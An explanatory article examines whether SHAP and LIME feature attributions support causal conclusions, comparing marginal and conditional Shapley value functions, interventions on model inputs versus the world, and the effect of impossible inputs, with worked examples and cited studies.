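# Are SHAP and LIME explanations causal?

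## What do SHAP and LIME compute, and what would make the result causal?

SHAP and LIME are widely used feature attribution methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. For a single prediction, such as a bank's estimate that a loan applicant will default, they give each input feature (income, age, number of open accounts) a score for its contribution. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a formula from game theory to divide the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction among the features. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of the case and uses the coefficients as scores.

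Researchers disagree about how far SHAP and LIME scores support causal conclusions. If income gets the largest score when a bank refuses a loan, for example, a causal reading would be that income is why the bank refused and that a higher income would have helped. The disagreement goes back to how the scores are computed. To find out what a feature contributes, the software has to compare the model's output with and without that feature. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software has to substitute a value for it.

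### The Shapley formula

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a formula for dividing a payoff among players who earn it together, when what each player adds depends on who has already joined. SHAP applies this formula by treating the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

A coalition S is a set of features that keep their actual values while the software fills in the rest. The value function v(S) is the model's average output over those filled-in values. It equals the model's average prediction when S is empty and the prediction for the case being explained when S contains every feature.

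Now let the features join one at a time, in some order. Each of them moves v by some amount when it joins, and the Shapley value of a feature is the average of that amount over all possible orders. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give an equivalent form that groups the orders by coalition. For n features it reads:

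φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain feature i. The right-hand bracket is what i adds to S, and the fraction is the share of all n! orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Why this average and not some other? Because it is the only way of dividing the payoff that satisfies four axioms:

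- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and v(empty).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player (many papers write "dummy"): a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, derives the same formula from a slightly different list of properties. A large part of Lundberg and Lee's case for the formula was that no other has all of those properties. They also showed that LIME's scores have the same additive form, a constant plus one number per feature, but that LIME's hand-picked settings do not generally reproduce the Shapley values.

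A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. Take a model with two yes/no features, each equal to 1 half the time and independent of the other:

f = 2·x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2

In this case, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, so the output is 5. The average output, v(empty), is 2. Keeping x1 at 1 and averaging over x2 gives v(1) = 3.5, and keeping x2 at 1 and averaging over x1 gives v(2) = 3. If x1 is added first, it contributes 1.5 and x2 then contributes another 1.5. If x2 is added first, it contributes 1 and x1 then contributes 2. Averaging over the two orders gives x1 a score of 1.75 and x2 a score of 1.25, which sum to 3, the difference between this prediction and the average.

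The axioms show where those numbers come from. Linearity lets us score each term of f separately. The term 2·x1 gives 1 point to x1 and nothing to x2, which is a null player in that term. The term x2 gives half a point to x2. The product is 1.5 above its own average in this case, and symmetry gives each feature 0.75 because both have the same role in it. This equal split comes from the axioms, since nothing in the program assigns half of the interaction to x1.

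### Filling the empty slot

The value 3.5 for v(1) is the average of the program's outputs on (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 2 and 5. Averaging is necessary because f needs two numbers and can't be run on 1 alone.

One solution is to train a new model for every subset of the features, as in Shapley regression values, an older method that Lundberg and Lee list. With 20 features, this takes more than a million models, and the resulting scores describe all of them together, whereas the applicant wanted to know about the one that turned them down. The usual approach is therefore to keep the original model and fill in values for the missing features. SHAP's KernelExplainer, the variant that works on any model, does this because most models cannot take arbitrary missing data. According to its documentation, it simulates a missing feature with the values that the feature takes in a background dataset,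 a sample of cases that the user supplies.

The scores depend on which values replace the missing features. For larger problems, the same documentation suggests a single reference value as one alternative to a full dataset. If a user of the small model above picks a reference case of all zeros, then v(empty) = 0, v(1) = 2 and v(2) = 1, and the scores for the same prediction become 3 and 2. Both this pair of scores and the earlier pair are correct, but they compare the case with different reference data. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution.

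Most of the argument about causality concerns two rules for drawing the filler from a population. Here, x_S denotes the actual values of the features in the coalition, and X_rest denotes the values of the other features, which now vary at random.

Marginal rule: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Conditional rule: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

Under the marginal rule, the software draws values for the missing features from the whole population, ignoring the features in the coalition. If the applicant is 19 years old and years of employment is missing, the value filled in may be 30 years. Under the conditional rule, the software draws only from cases that match the applicant on the features in the coalition, so a 19-year-old gets the work history of other 19-year-olds. The first rule gives marginal Shapley values, and the second gives conditional Shapley values. The two generally differ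 unless the features are independent, in which case matching makes no difference.

The clearest example of how far they can differ is an extreme case that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use for their own argument in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. In this case, which I'll call the two-copy data, two yes/no features are each 1 half the time and always take the same value, so only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. Running the same f as before at (1, 1) gives the following.

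| Data and rule | v(empty) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features, either rule | 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Two-copy data, marginal rule | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Two-copy data, conditional rule | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The average prediction is 2.5 under both rules because, when both features are missing, the software draws their values together, so they still match. Under the conditional rule, knowing that x1 = 1 determines the prediction, since x2 must then be 1 too, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit. The marginal rule treats the two features separately, but to do so it runs the program on (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are impossible inputs, meaning combinations of feature values that cannot occur in the data's population. The conditional scores therefore depend only on f's outputs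 for the two possible inputs, while the marginal scores also depend on its outputs for the two impossible ones.

### What SHAP defines and what it runs

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using the conditional rule, so their value function is the model's expected output given the known features. Computing this exactly is hard because it requires a separate conditional distribution for each coalition, and n features have 2^n coalitions. They therefore assumed that the features are independent, which replaces the conditional rule with the marginal one. They also gave the option of assuming that the model is linear, which allows the software to replace each missing feature with its average and run the model once.

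SHAP's best-known algorithm, Kernel SHAP, is defined with a conditional expectation but computed with a marginal one. Kumar and colleagues classified the methods of the time by this distinction and found the same mismatch in Kernel SHAP's predecessor, Shapley sampling values. Quantitative Input Influence, an earlier method that borrowed from causal inference, was marginal in both definition and computation, and a few newer methods were conditional in both. Janzing and colleagues consider the mismatch fortunate. They hold that the marginal rule is the right one, as an intervention on the program's inputs, and that attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more closely are misguided.

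The SHAP package is still being actively developed; version 0.52.0 came out in May 2026, according to SHAP's *Release notes*. The rule a user gets today depends on the explainer they call and what they pass to it. SHAP's general-purpose Explainer class takes a "masker" that hides features. If the user passes it a table of background data, it uses the package's standard masker for tabular data, Independent, which applies the marginal rule by averaging the model's output over the background rows (at most 100 by default). KernelExplainer works the same way. For linear models, the user can choose the rule. The documentation of SHAP's LinearExplainer assigns the Independent and Partition maskers to the marginal rule and the Impute masker to the conditional one. The Impute masker estimates the missing values from their correlations with the remaining features.

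Tree models are common in work on tabular data, and SHAP's TreeExplainer can compute scores for them in two ways. Under the "auto" setting, the default since version 0.47 (March 2025), it applies the marginal rule if the user supplies background data. Otherwise, it follows the branches of the trees and weights them by how many training examples went down each one. Kumar and colleagues count this path-based procedure as an estimate of the conditional rule, though it gives no credit to features absent from the trees, since the trees hold no information about them. Two analysts can therefore use TreeExplainer on the same model and case and get scores with different meanings because only one of them supplied background data.

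### Seeing and setting

Both formulas are averages of a program's output, and so far neither has anything causal in it. To ask whether they answer a causal question, we need a notation for such questions, and nearly everyone in this debate uses Judea Pearl's.

A causal analysis begins with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article on SHAP's own website, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues draw one for a simulated company that wants its subscribers to renew. A customer's need for the product affects both the discount they get and their chance of renewal. Product need is therefore a confounder, a common cause that links discount and renewal whether or not discounts affect renewal. Sales calls lead to further interactions with the customer, which affect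 renewal, so interactions are a mediator, a step between cause and effect. Product need and the number of bugs a customer runs into both affect the number they report, which makes bugs reported a collider, a variable where two arrows meet. A collider creates a link between its causes only when the analysis controls for it. For example, among customers who reported no bugs, having run into many suggests little need for the product.

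Observing a large discount and setting one have different implications for renewal because the customer's need is a confounder. The company's sales staff give large discounts to customers who seem lukewarm, so the customers with large discounts in the records tend not to renew. But granting a customer a large discount doesn't change that customer's need, and in the simulation the discount itself has a small positive effect on renewal.

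Pearl's do-operator distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among cases where X happens to equal x. E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y when somebody sets X to x from outside, which cuts X off from its usual causes and lets everything downstream of X respond. To get the true effect of a feature, Dillon and colleagues rerun their simulation with that feature fixed, recompute all the variables that depend on it, and average the renewals. The observational average also reflects any association along a backdoor path, which *cc-Shapley* (2026) defines as a path that leaves a variable against the direction of an arrow pointing into it. One example is discount ← product need → renewal. Setting the discount removes the arrow into it and closes that path.

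In some graphs, the two quantities differ only in how they weight the other features. Janzing and colleagues consider three features that share a hidden common cause and all affect Y. To predict Y after observing X1 = x1, one averages over the other two features with weights p(x2, x3 | x1). To predict Y after setting X1 = x1, one uses weights p(x2, x3), because setting X1 gives no information about the other two. These calculations resemble the conditional and marginal rules, respectively. The resemblance causes a good deal of trouble because it holds only for some graphs.

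For example, suppose the features in the two-copy data describe real people, a program computes f from them, and nobody knows why the features always match. A hidden coin flip might determine both features, x1 might cause x2, or x2 might cause x1. All three possibilities would produce exactly the same records.

| Why the features match | Average of f on seeing x1 = 1 | On setting x1 = 1 | On seeing x2 = 1 | On setting x2 = 1 |
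|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden common cause | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 3 |
| x1 causes x2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| x2 causes x1 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 |

The columns for seeing are the same in every row because the records determine them. The columns for setting differ between rows, and no number of additional records would show which row is true. The marginal rule's values, 3.5 and 3, are both correct for the hidden common cause, but at least one is wrong in every other row. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) gives the general result for a linear model: Shapley values computed from the causal graph equal the marginal ones when a confounder is behind two features, but not when there is a chain from one feature to the other. The conditional rule's values, 5 and 5, are not both correct in any row. If x1 causes x2, then observing x2 = 1 gives information about x1, and the conditional rule credits x2 with that information.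 *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) calls this an anti-causal effect and concludes that both rules ignore the causal structure of the data.

### The model and the world

One reply to that verdict depends on what Y is. Janzing and colleagues separate a person's true features from the numbers entered into the program. The numbers ordinarily copy the features, but someone can change a number in the input file without changing the person. If we change x1 this way in the two-copy data and draw x2 from the population, the program's average output is 3.5 in all three worlds, because editing the entry for x1 does not affect the entry for x2.

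This is a question about how the model's output changes when its inputs change. It is a causal question, but answering it doesn't require a causal graph of the world, because a program's inputs cause its output by construction. A question about the world asks how the outcome, or the prediction, changes when something outside the computer changes. The table above applies in full to that question, and someone has to specify a causal graph to answer it.

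The literature uses "interventional" for both the marginal rule and the causal rule, which has confused many readers. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) writes the marginal rule as E[f(x) | do(S)] and calls the result interventional Shapley values. The SHAP package adopted the label for its tree option, which its documentation describes as treating dependent features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference". *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes the same option as changing features without considering their joint distribution. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), however, the "interventional value function" is E[Y | do(S = x_S)] in a causal graph of the world, where setting one feature can alter others. On the two-copy data, if x1 causes x2, the value for the coalition of x1 alone is 3.5 under the marginal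 rule and 5 under the causal one.

In the subscription example, an analyst who raises the number of sales calls entered into the renewal model, and changes nothing else, learns how the prediction responds to that one input. Ordering another call to a customer changes more than that input. According to the graph of Dillon and colleagues, the call increases interactions and slightly increases product need, which in turn affects the discount, monthly usage and the bugs the customer reports. Several of the model's inputs then change together, and the prediction responds to all of them. The effect on actual renewal can differ from the change in the prediction, because renewal depends directly on product need, which is not among the model's inputs.

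## Is filling in a feature at random an intervention on the model?

Lundberg and Lee used the marginal rule to approximate the conditional one, and the approximation is exact only when the features are independent. Other researchers defend the marginal rule as correct in its own right. They argue that overwriting some of a program's inputs with random values and averaging the outputs is an experiment on the program, and that the average measures a causal effect in the ordinary sense.

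### Overwriting an entry in a hiring program

Datta, Sen and Zick set out the idea in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* in 2016, a year before SHAP appeared. They imagine a program that screens applicants for a moving company. Its inputs include gender and weight-lifting ability, and the men in the data can lift more on average, so a low approval rate for women could come from either input. The program approves 20% of women. When an analyst replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value and reruns the program, the approval rate stays the same. Doing this with lifting ability instead raises women's hiring by 20%. So the program relies on lifting ability and does not use gender. The distinction could matter in court, where an employer might defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

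The random draw works like random assignment in a drug trial. It makes the overwritten feature independent of everything that usually goes with it, so any change in the output must come from that feature. Datta and colleagues define the Quantitative Input Influence (QII) of a feature as the resulting change in some quantity of interest, which can be one person's result, the approval rate of a group or the gap between two groups.

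Overwriting features one at a time can miss the influence they have only in combination. If a program approves only people who are both old and rich, changing only the age or only the income of a young, poor applicant makes no difference, but changing both does. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on US census data to predict income. For more than half of the 19,537 people they checked, no single feature had any influence on the result. They therefore also overwrite sets of features, drawing the values for a whole set together, and combine the results with the Shapley formula. For one person's result, this gives the marginal Shapley values.

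In one of their cases, they trained another classifier on a US survey of young people to predict who had a history of arrests. It flagged a man with no history of drug use or smoking, and the largest scores went to his race, year of birth and gender. Since overwriting an entry breaks its correlations with the others, the score for race shows that the classifier was using the race entry itself.

### The derivation

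QII predates Lundberg and Lee's conditional rule, so it does not address it. Janzing and colleagues do, with a short derivation in Pearl's notation. The derivation relies on their distinction between a person's true features (X̃1, X̃2, ...) and the inputs the program receives (X1, X2, ...). Y is the program's output.

In the causal graph, each true feature has an arrow to its own input, and each input has an arrow to Y. No arrow runs from one input to another. The true features may affect one another or share hidden causes in any way.

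Now set the inputs in a coalition S to the values x_S:

1. The intervention cuts the arrows that run from the true features into those inputs. The people themselves stay as they were.
2. The remaining inputs go on copying their true features. They therefore keep the joint distribution they have in the whole population, including any dependence among themselves.
3. The program computes f from the fixed values and the copied ones.

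The average output is therefore

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

and the right-hand side is the marginal rule.

Observing an input differs from setting it. If the age entry in a loan file reads 19, the applicant is 19 and has probably not worked for long, so the entry for years of employment is probably small. This inference follows a backdoor path from the age entry back to the person's true age, across to their true work history, and forward to the employment entry. The conditional rule includes this path. Typing 19 over somebody's age closes it, because the typed number gives no information about how long that person has worked.

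The three steps don't depend on how age and employment are related in the world. This is an advantage over any method that needs a causal graph of the world, because such graphs are usually open to dispute, while the arrows from a program's inputs to its output are not. But the analyst has to be able to change each input separately. If the software calculates a debt-to-income ratio from the income entry, changing the income also changes the ratio, and the graph needs another arrow, from income to the ratio.

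### A feature that the program ignores

Janzing and colleagues apply this to the two-copy data with the program f = x1. The program ignores x2, but x2 always equals x1 in the population.

| Rule | v(empty) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | x1 | 1/2 | x1 | x1 − 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | x1 | x2 | x1 | x1/2 − 1/4 | x1/2 − 1/4 |

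Under the conditional rule, learning x2 first reveals x1, which has the same value, so v moves from 1/2 to x1. Learning x2 after x1 adds nothing. The attribution to x2 is the average of these two contributions, x1/2 − 1/4. For a person with both features equal to 1, the unused x2 gets 1/4, the same as x1, which determines the output. Under the marginal rule, x2 adds nothing in either order, so it gets zero.

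This does not breach the null-player axiom, which Shapley values are supposed to satisfy. As Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) explain in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, the axiom is about the value function v, and under the conditional rule v changes when x2 joins. They argue instead for a requirement on the program f, called Dummy, that a feature must score zero if changing it never changes f, whatever values the other features take. To check how often the conditional rule fails this requirement on real data, they fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to the records of 442 patients. The model used three of the ten available features, and the conditional rule gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

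Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, reach the same requirement with a different argument. In their version of the moving company, half the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The program hires every man and ignores lifting. For a man who lifts well, the output is 0.10 above average. The conditional rule splits this equally between gender and lifting, which hides that the program discriminates on gender alone. The marginal rule gives all of it to gender.

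Their proof that the marginal rule always gives a score of zero to a feature the program doesn't use requires no causal graph. They show that a marginal Shapley value is an average over comparisons with single reference cases. In each comparison, the software starts from the reference case, copies in the applicant's entries one at a time and reruns the program after each. If the program doesn't use an entry, copying it never changes the output, so the feature scores zero in every comparison and therefore on average. This holds whatever population the reference cases come from.

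The population still affects the scores of the features the program does use. Merrick and Taly explain the prediction for a rejected LendingClub borrower by comparing the borrower first with all applicants and then with accepted applicants only. Income and credit score both get 0.00 in the first comparison and 0.02 in the second. Both results describe interventions on the program, with different replacement values.

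Chen and colleagues doubt that a feature the model doesn't use should always score zero. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to US health-survey data, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI). The conditional rule still gave BMI a score, because BMI is correlated with features in the model. They think such scores could be useful when a lender removes a protected attribute from its model, because the model may still depend on that attribute through other inputs, and a conditional score could reveal this. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the same behaviour dangerous, because an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to the attribute.

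Experiments by Datta and colleagues separate the two worries. They trained classifiers on the census data with and without gender as an input. For logistic regression, removing gender took its QII from 0.036 to 0, while the correlation between gender and the classifier's output fell only from 0.218 to 0.215. The QII had to be 0 once gender was removed, so that result is no evidence for the method. The correlation shows that removing an input can leave almost all of the association in place. A user of the marginal rule can still look for the inputs responsible by measuring the effect of each on the gap between groups. When Datta and colleagues did this for a census classifier that had gender as an input, marital status had more influence than gender on the gap between the sexes.

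### Experiments with linear models

Janzing and colleagues also tested the two rules numerically in 2019. They used linear models and took the true attribution of feature j to be α_j(x_j − E[X_j]), its coefficient times its difference from its average. In the first experiments the features were Gaussian, and each run used new random coefficients and a new case to explain. They fixed one coefficient at zero in the models with three features, and three coefficients at zero in the models with ten.

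The other experiment used smartphone recordings of human activity, with 10,299 cases and 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained the prediction for a random case. They computed marginal scores with SHAP's KernelExplainer and conditional scores with the R package shapr. They conclude from the errors that the marginal rule is the better choice.

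It could hardly have done worse, because the true attribution is the marginal score. For a linear model, the marginal rule gives

v(S) = α_0 + Σ (j in S) α_j x_j + Σ (j not in S) α_j E[X_j]

In a linear model, when feature i joins a coalition, x_i replaces E[X_i] and nothing else changes. The feature therefore contributes α_i(x_i − E[X_i]) in every order, where α_i is its coefficient, and Chen and colleagues give this formula for its marginal score. The only errors left for the marginal rule come from sampling. In the smartphone experiment, for example, the software computed the scores from the first 1,000 cases, while the benchmark used averages over the whole dataset. A feature with a coefficient of zero has no sampling error, and Janzing and colleagues note that their most precise marginal results in the Gaussian experiments came mainly from such features.

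The benchmark is sensible for a question about the model, because moving one input of a linear model from its average to its actual value changes the output by exactly the benchmark amount, whatever the other inputs are. But someone who prefers the conditional rule has no reason to accept this benchmark, so the experiments only measure how much the two rules differ.

A 2020 loan experiment by Chen and colleagues has a similar circularity. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by one rule or the other, and reset up to ten of them to their averages in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. In a logistic regression the log odds are a linear function of the features, so resetting a feature changes them by the size of its marginal score.

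The case for the marginal rule therefore depends on the derivation and the proof about unused features. Researchers have since examined the limits of that proof.

### What a score of zero shows

An unused feature gets a marginal score of zero, but so can a feature the model uses. Merrick and Taly found a case close to this in a model of hourly bike rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, temperature scored 47 and the hour of the day only 3. Yet in more than 60% of the comparisons with single reference cases, the hour had the largest score in absolute value. The hour's scores were positive in some comparisons and negative in others, so they nearly cancelled in the average.

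The cancellation can be exact for every person in the data. One example is the program f = x1 + 2·x2 − 2·x1·x2 on the two-copy data. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1 when x2 = 0 and decreases it by 1 when x2 = 1. At (1, 1), x1 contributes +0.5 if it joins first and −0.5 if it joins second, so it scores zero. The contributions are the same at (0, 0). No other inputs occur in this population, so x1 has a marginal score of zero in every record, even though changing x1 alone always changes the output.

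Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can also happen with continuous features. Many scientists average the absolute SHAP scores of each feature over their data and drop the features with small averages. The paper proves that a feature is safe to drop if its marginal score is zero at every combination of values that the features can take separately, including impossible inputs. In the example above, x1 scores 0.5 at (1, 0), which shows that the model depends on it. They recommend shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the scores, and show that a small average on the shuffled data guarantees that removing the feature has only a small effect.

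### Effects between features in the world

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) report in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that the marginal rule now dominates recent work and the most widely used packages, and that SHAP's creators came to favour it for its causal interpretation. That interpretation is narrow, because Janzing and colleagues limit Y in a footnote to the program's output, which excludes anything outside the computer. The interventions in their derivation change entries in a file.

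Suppose that in the two-copy data, x1 records whether an applicant took a training course, and x2 records whether they hold a licence that everyone who takes the course receives and nobody else can get. A lender's program returns x2 and ignores x1. The marginal rule gives the course a score of zero, which is correct for the program. But if every applicant took the course, they would all hold the licence, and the average prediction would rise from 1/2 to 1. An applicant who took the zero to mean that the course wouldn't help might skip it and miss the only way to get the licence. *Causal Shapley Values* criticizes the marginal rule for leaving out effects of this kind, which a feature has through other features.

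The gap between filling in a feature at random and intervening on it is wider when the question is about the real outcome. Whitehouse and colleagues cite the causal interpretation in favour of the marginal rule, but they apply the rule to the true average outcome for people with given features, for uses such as deciding which patients should get a risky drug. Nobody can change a patient's blood pressure while keeping everything else about the patient the same. For outcomes like these, the marginal average equals the effect of an intervention only under some causal graphs of the world. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* compares the rules on a simulated salary example and concludes that neither marginal nor conditional scores give insights that reliably apply to the real world.

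Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, accepts the marginal rule for interventional questions about the prediction function, and treats the conditional rule as a way to find which features carry information about the prediction. According to *FADO* (2026), the marginal rule is limited because applying the derivation to the features themselves amounts to assuming a flat causal graph, in which no feature affects any other. If one feature does affect another, fixing the first and drawing the second at random can produce pairs of values that occur neither in the data nor after any real-world intervention.

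## What do the scores mean when the filled-in inputs are impossible?

The marginal rule joins part of one person's record to part of another's, and the result may describe a person who could not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from US census data, where a model predicts income. Suppose the person whose prediction we want to explain has never married. When marital status is in the coalition and relationship (the person's role in the family) is missing, the software copies relationship from a random record, which may say "husband". The model then predicts the income of a never-married husband, and that prediction goes into the average.

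Impossible inputs are almost unavoidable when developers calculate some features from others. Kumar and colleagues consider a dataset with two independent, normally distributed features, x1 and x2, and a third that is their product, x3 = x1·x2. If x1 is 2 and x2 is 3, x3 has to be 6. But when the coalition contains only x1 and x2, x3 is drawn at random and will almost never be exactly 6, so nearly every input used to calculate v(1,2) is impossible.

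In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) measured how often SHAP evaluates impossible inputs. They looked for strict rules in the data, such as each age belonging to exactly one life stage, and counted the coalitions that broke at least one. With only two features, age and life stage, 31.8% did. Over nine fuller datasets, the averages ranged from 64% to 74%, depending on the sampling method and the group of datasets. These figures exclude combinations that are possible but very unlikely.

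### Four programs that agree on every real case

Impossible inputs can affect the scores, as the two-copy data show. Only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur in those data, and each of the four programs below returns 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). The scores are for (1, 1).

| Program | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Marginal scores of x1 and x2 | Conditional scores of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
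| x1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x1·x2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x1 + 10·x1·(1 − x2) | 11 | 0 | 3 and −2.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The last program has the oddest scores. Keeping x1 at 1 and drawing x2 at random gives outputs of 11 and 1, so v(1) = 6. Keeping x2 at 1 and drawing x1 at random gives 0 and 1, so v(2) = 0.5. The average prediction is 0.5 and the prediction for this case is 1. Feature x1 adds 5.5 if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins second, which averages to 3. Feature x2 adds nothing if it joins first and −5 if it joins second, which averages to −2.5. The scores sum to 0.5, the difference between this prediction and the average, but each is at least five times that size in magnitude.

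The pattern holds for any program that returns 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). If a is its output at (1, 0) and b its output at (0, 1), the marginal scores at (1, 1) are

x1: (1 + a − b)/4

x2: (1 + b − a)/4

The total is always 0.5 because the possible inputs determine it. How the two features share that total depends only on a − b, the difference between the program's outputs for the two impossible inputs. A developer could test the program on every record in the population without learning anything about a or b.

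### Untrained behaviour, or a real difference between programs?

Kumar and colleagues hold that these outputs have no place in an explanation. A model learns from cases in its training data, and the data contain no never-married husbands and no x3 that differs from x1·x2. The model's outputs for such inputs are by-products of the learning algorithm and have no necessary bearing on the prediction being explained, yet they change the scores. In the last program of the table, everyone with x2 = 1 gets an output of 1 and everyone with x2 = 0 gets 0, but x2 gets a score of −2.5, as though having x2 = 1 lowered a person's output. Kumar and colleagues call intervening on features in this way "inherently misleading". A developer can even build a model whose explanations hide how it behaves on real cases.

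Defenders of the marginal rule can accept this arithmetic and draw the opposite conclusion. They take the scores to describe the program, which has an output for every input it accepts, whether or not a person could have those features. The programs x1 and x2 read different entries, and the conditional scores can't show which entry each program reads.

That can matter in practice, because inputs that are impossible in one population may be possible in another. Suppose again that x1 records whether someone took a training course and x2 records whether they hold the licence that everyone who takes the course receives. If a second school starts awarding the licence, the input (0, 1) starts to occur. A lender running the program x2 will treat the new licence holders like the old ones, while a lender running x1 will treat them like people without a licence. The two programs already had different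 marginal scores before the second school started awarding licences. Impossible inputs can also enter a system by mistake. An engineer checking the last program in the table would want to know that one mistyped entry raises its output from 1 to 11.

Different programs can still get the same marginal scores. For example, x1 + x2 − x1·x2, which returns 1 whenever either feature is 1, differs from x1·x2 on both impossible inputs. But a − b is zero for each function, so both get scores of 0.25 and 0.25. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study this problem more generally in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if knowing it narrows the functions the model could be to a less complex set. They prove that SHAP scores are informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth. Under the marginal rule, part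 of the difficulty is that the scores depend on the function's values where there are no data, so they may reveal little about its behaviour on real inputs.

Kumar and colleagues' objection seems much stronger against some rows of the table than others. The scores 3 and −2.5 are hard to use for anyone who wants to know how the program treats people, since nobody can receive the 11 that produced them. The objection seems weaker against the difference between x1 and x2. If one entry were race and the other a close proxy for it, many people would want to know which of the two the program read.

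In a 2019 experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then averaged its Shapley values over the data. Marital status scored higher than relationship under the marginal rule, but the two features tied under the conditional rule because they are so closely correlated. Frye and colleagues object that the marginal calculation evaluates the network far from the region where it is valid. Yet they also take its result as a sign that the network depends more directly on marital status, as a defender of the marginal rule would.

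### What models do where there are no data

How much impossible inputs distort the scores depends on how the model extrapolates, meaning what it returns outside the range of its training data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) studied this with permutation importance, an older method that shuffles one column of the data and measures how much worse the predictions become. Like SHAP, it fills in values without regard to the other features.

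They generated data from a known formula, so that they could check the results:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

Every feature was spread evenly between 0 and 1. The features were independent, except in some runs where x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9. The researchers trained random forests (averages of many decision trees), small neural networks and linear models on samples of 2,000 observations. They then ranked the features by permutation importance, averaging over repeated simulations.

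With independent features, all three kinds of model gave the ranking that the coefficients imply. With the correlation, the linear models kept the correct order, but the forests and the networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient. They also often ranked x1 and x2 above x9, which has a larger coefficient. In a variant with samples of 100 to 5,000 observations, larger samples eliminated the distortion when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

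A simpler simulation shows where the distortion comes from. Here y depends only on x1, while x2 has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The data lie along a diagonal, with almost no data in the corner where x1 is high and x2 is low. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf, so its predictions for the empty corner must be based on cases from elsewhere. In some trees these cases come from the end of the diagonal where both features are high, and in others from the end where both are low. In the second kind of tree, lowering x2 alone lowers the prediction, so x2 looks important. Neural networks go wrong in a different way. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of this kind, the networks' predictions differed widely from one another away from the diagonal.

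In linear models, correlation between features provably doesn't cause this distortion, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. The two-copy data is still ambiguous, even though the programs x1 and x2 are both linear. If two features always match, the data can't determine how a linear model should divide the weight between them.

Hooker and Mentch judged the rankings against the formula that generated the data. Shuffling gives the right ranking when applied to the formula itself, so the errors come from the fitted models. The random forest does respond to x2 in the empty corners, and permutation importance correctly detects this. A defender of the marginal rule can therefore accept the whole experiment, but it would be a mistake to treat the forest's ranking as a description of the process that produced the data.

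Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-feature test in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. The correlation again raised the importance of x1 and x2 in random forests, but it barely changed their importance in neural networks, which explained about 99% of the variance in new samples. The distortion that Hooker and Mentch saw in networks is therefore avoidable, at least on a problem this simple.

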